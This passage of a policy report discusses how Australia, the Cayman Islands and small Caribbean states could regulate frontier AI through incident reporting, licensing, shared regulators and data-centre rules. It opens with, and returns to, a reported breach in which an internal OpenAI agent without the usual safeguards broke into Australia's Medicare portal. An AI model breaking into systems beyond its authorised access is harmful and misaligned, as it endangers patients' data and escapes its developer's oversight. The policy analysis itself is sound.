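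Political pressure got some response from OpenAI. Albanese complained to its chief executive, Sam Altman. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of a parliamentary committee and described new security measures, as White reported in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*. OpenAI was also under pressure in America and Europe over similar incidents, so it is hard to tell how much Australia contributed to the change.

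Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the measures the government proposed on 10 November include a new regulator. It could penalise companies for breaching safety duties, refusing independent checks of their models by Australia's AI Safety Institute, or failing to report cyber incidents "rapidly". The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review, one of which suggests a new criminal offence for a company whose model does harm that the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent.

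None of this is law yet. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported that new AI laws would start in 2027. The review recommended only that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026), which is more cautious than the government's announcement.

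The new law's definition of a model will matter as much as its penalties. The agent that broke into the Medicare site was internal to OpenAI and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. A law that covered only products on sale in Australia would not have applied to it. The European Commission faces the same difficulty over research and testing. Australia could instead make developers responsible for damage their agents cause to Australian computers, wherever the agents run and whether or not they are for sale. It could probably collect a fine from OpenAI, which has Australian customers, but not from a company with no business there.

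### The Cayman Islands and other small islands

Australia has about 28 million people and its own AI Safety Institute. The Cayman Islands have fewer than 100,000 people, but a large share of the world's hedge funds are legally based there. If a fund administrator there used a faulty AI model to value investments or check customers, pension savers in New York or London could lose money.

The Cayman Islands Monetary Authority, the islands' financial regulator, has neither the staff nor the computing power to test frontier models as Britain does, and no developer would retrain a model for such a small market. But the regulator licenses banks and fund administrators, and it already requires licensed firms to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. It could add AI failures to that duty without creating a new agency.

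Regulators in two of the countries in the study, Israel and India, kept their existing reporting systems and only widened the list of events to report. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority told financial firms to file a report when they suspect somebody has used generative AI or a deepfake for fraud. India added AI-assisted attacks to the cyber incidents that organisations must report within six hours.

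The Cayman regulator could also require large financial firms to hold recent independent test results for any model they use in important decisions. A bank with thousands of staff worldwide would have a better chance than the regulator of getting those results from a developer. The regulator could accept tests from Britain or the EU and use its own staff to check how local firms use the model. If it asked for too much, though, some funds might move to another territory, a risk that opponents of public company registers also raised.

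Small islands can also share a regulator. The Eastern Caribbean Central Bank serves eight island economies, including Antigua and Barbuda, Anguilla and Montserrat, and a single team of AI specialists there could advise all of them. An island with little finance or other licensed business would gain less from a shared team because it has fewer companies it can give orders to.

### Which powers these countries have

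Even a small country acting alone can attach conditions to licences and government contracts, and punish people who use AI to commit crimes on its territory. It also controls its land, electricity and water. In July 2026 Australia announced plans to use this control to regulate large data centres. They would have to put as much electricity into the grid as they use and meet standards for water efficiency, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Australian Government announces mandatory AI standards for large-scale data centres* (2026). The government was still consulting on AI training and large data centres in September, in *Getting it right* (2026), a paper from the prime minister's department (PM&C). Such conditions apply to a building and its operator, and do not by themselves make the models inside safer.

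A few countries also control supplies frontier developers need. Leicht names chips from Taiwan, high-bandwidth memory from South Korea and chipmaking machines from the Dutch company ASML. Any of these governments could threaten to withhold supplies in return for access or safety measures. But doing so would hurt some of that country's most valuable companies, and Taiwan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their defence.

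Most middle powers need to act as a group to make a developer change its model. The EU, for example, can fine a frontier developer and demand its test results. France and Germany have no binding rules of their own for general-purpose AI and rely on EU law. Countries outside the EU could agree on the same test reports and combine their accident records. They would not need a treaty, but they would have to agree on common definitions.

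Even as a group, these countries could not guarantee their access to an American model if Washington ordered it cut off, and they could not recall weights that people had already downloaded. They could punish a developer for failing to monitor its agents, but they would still depend on the developer or the victim to discover a breach like the one in Australia.
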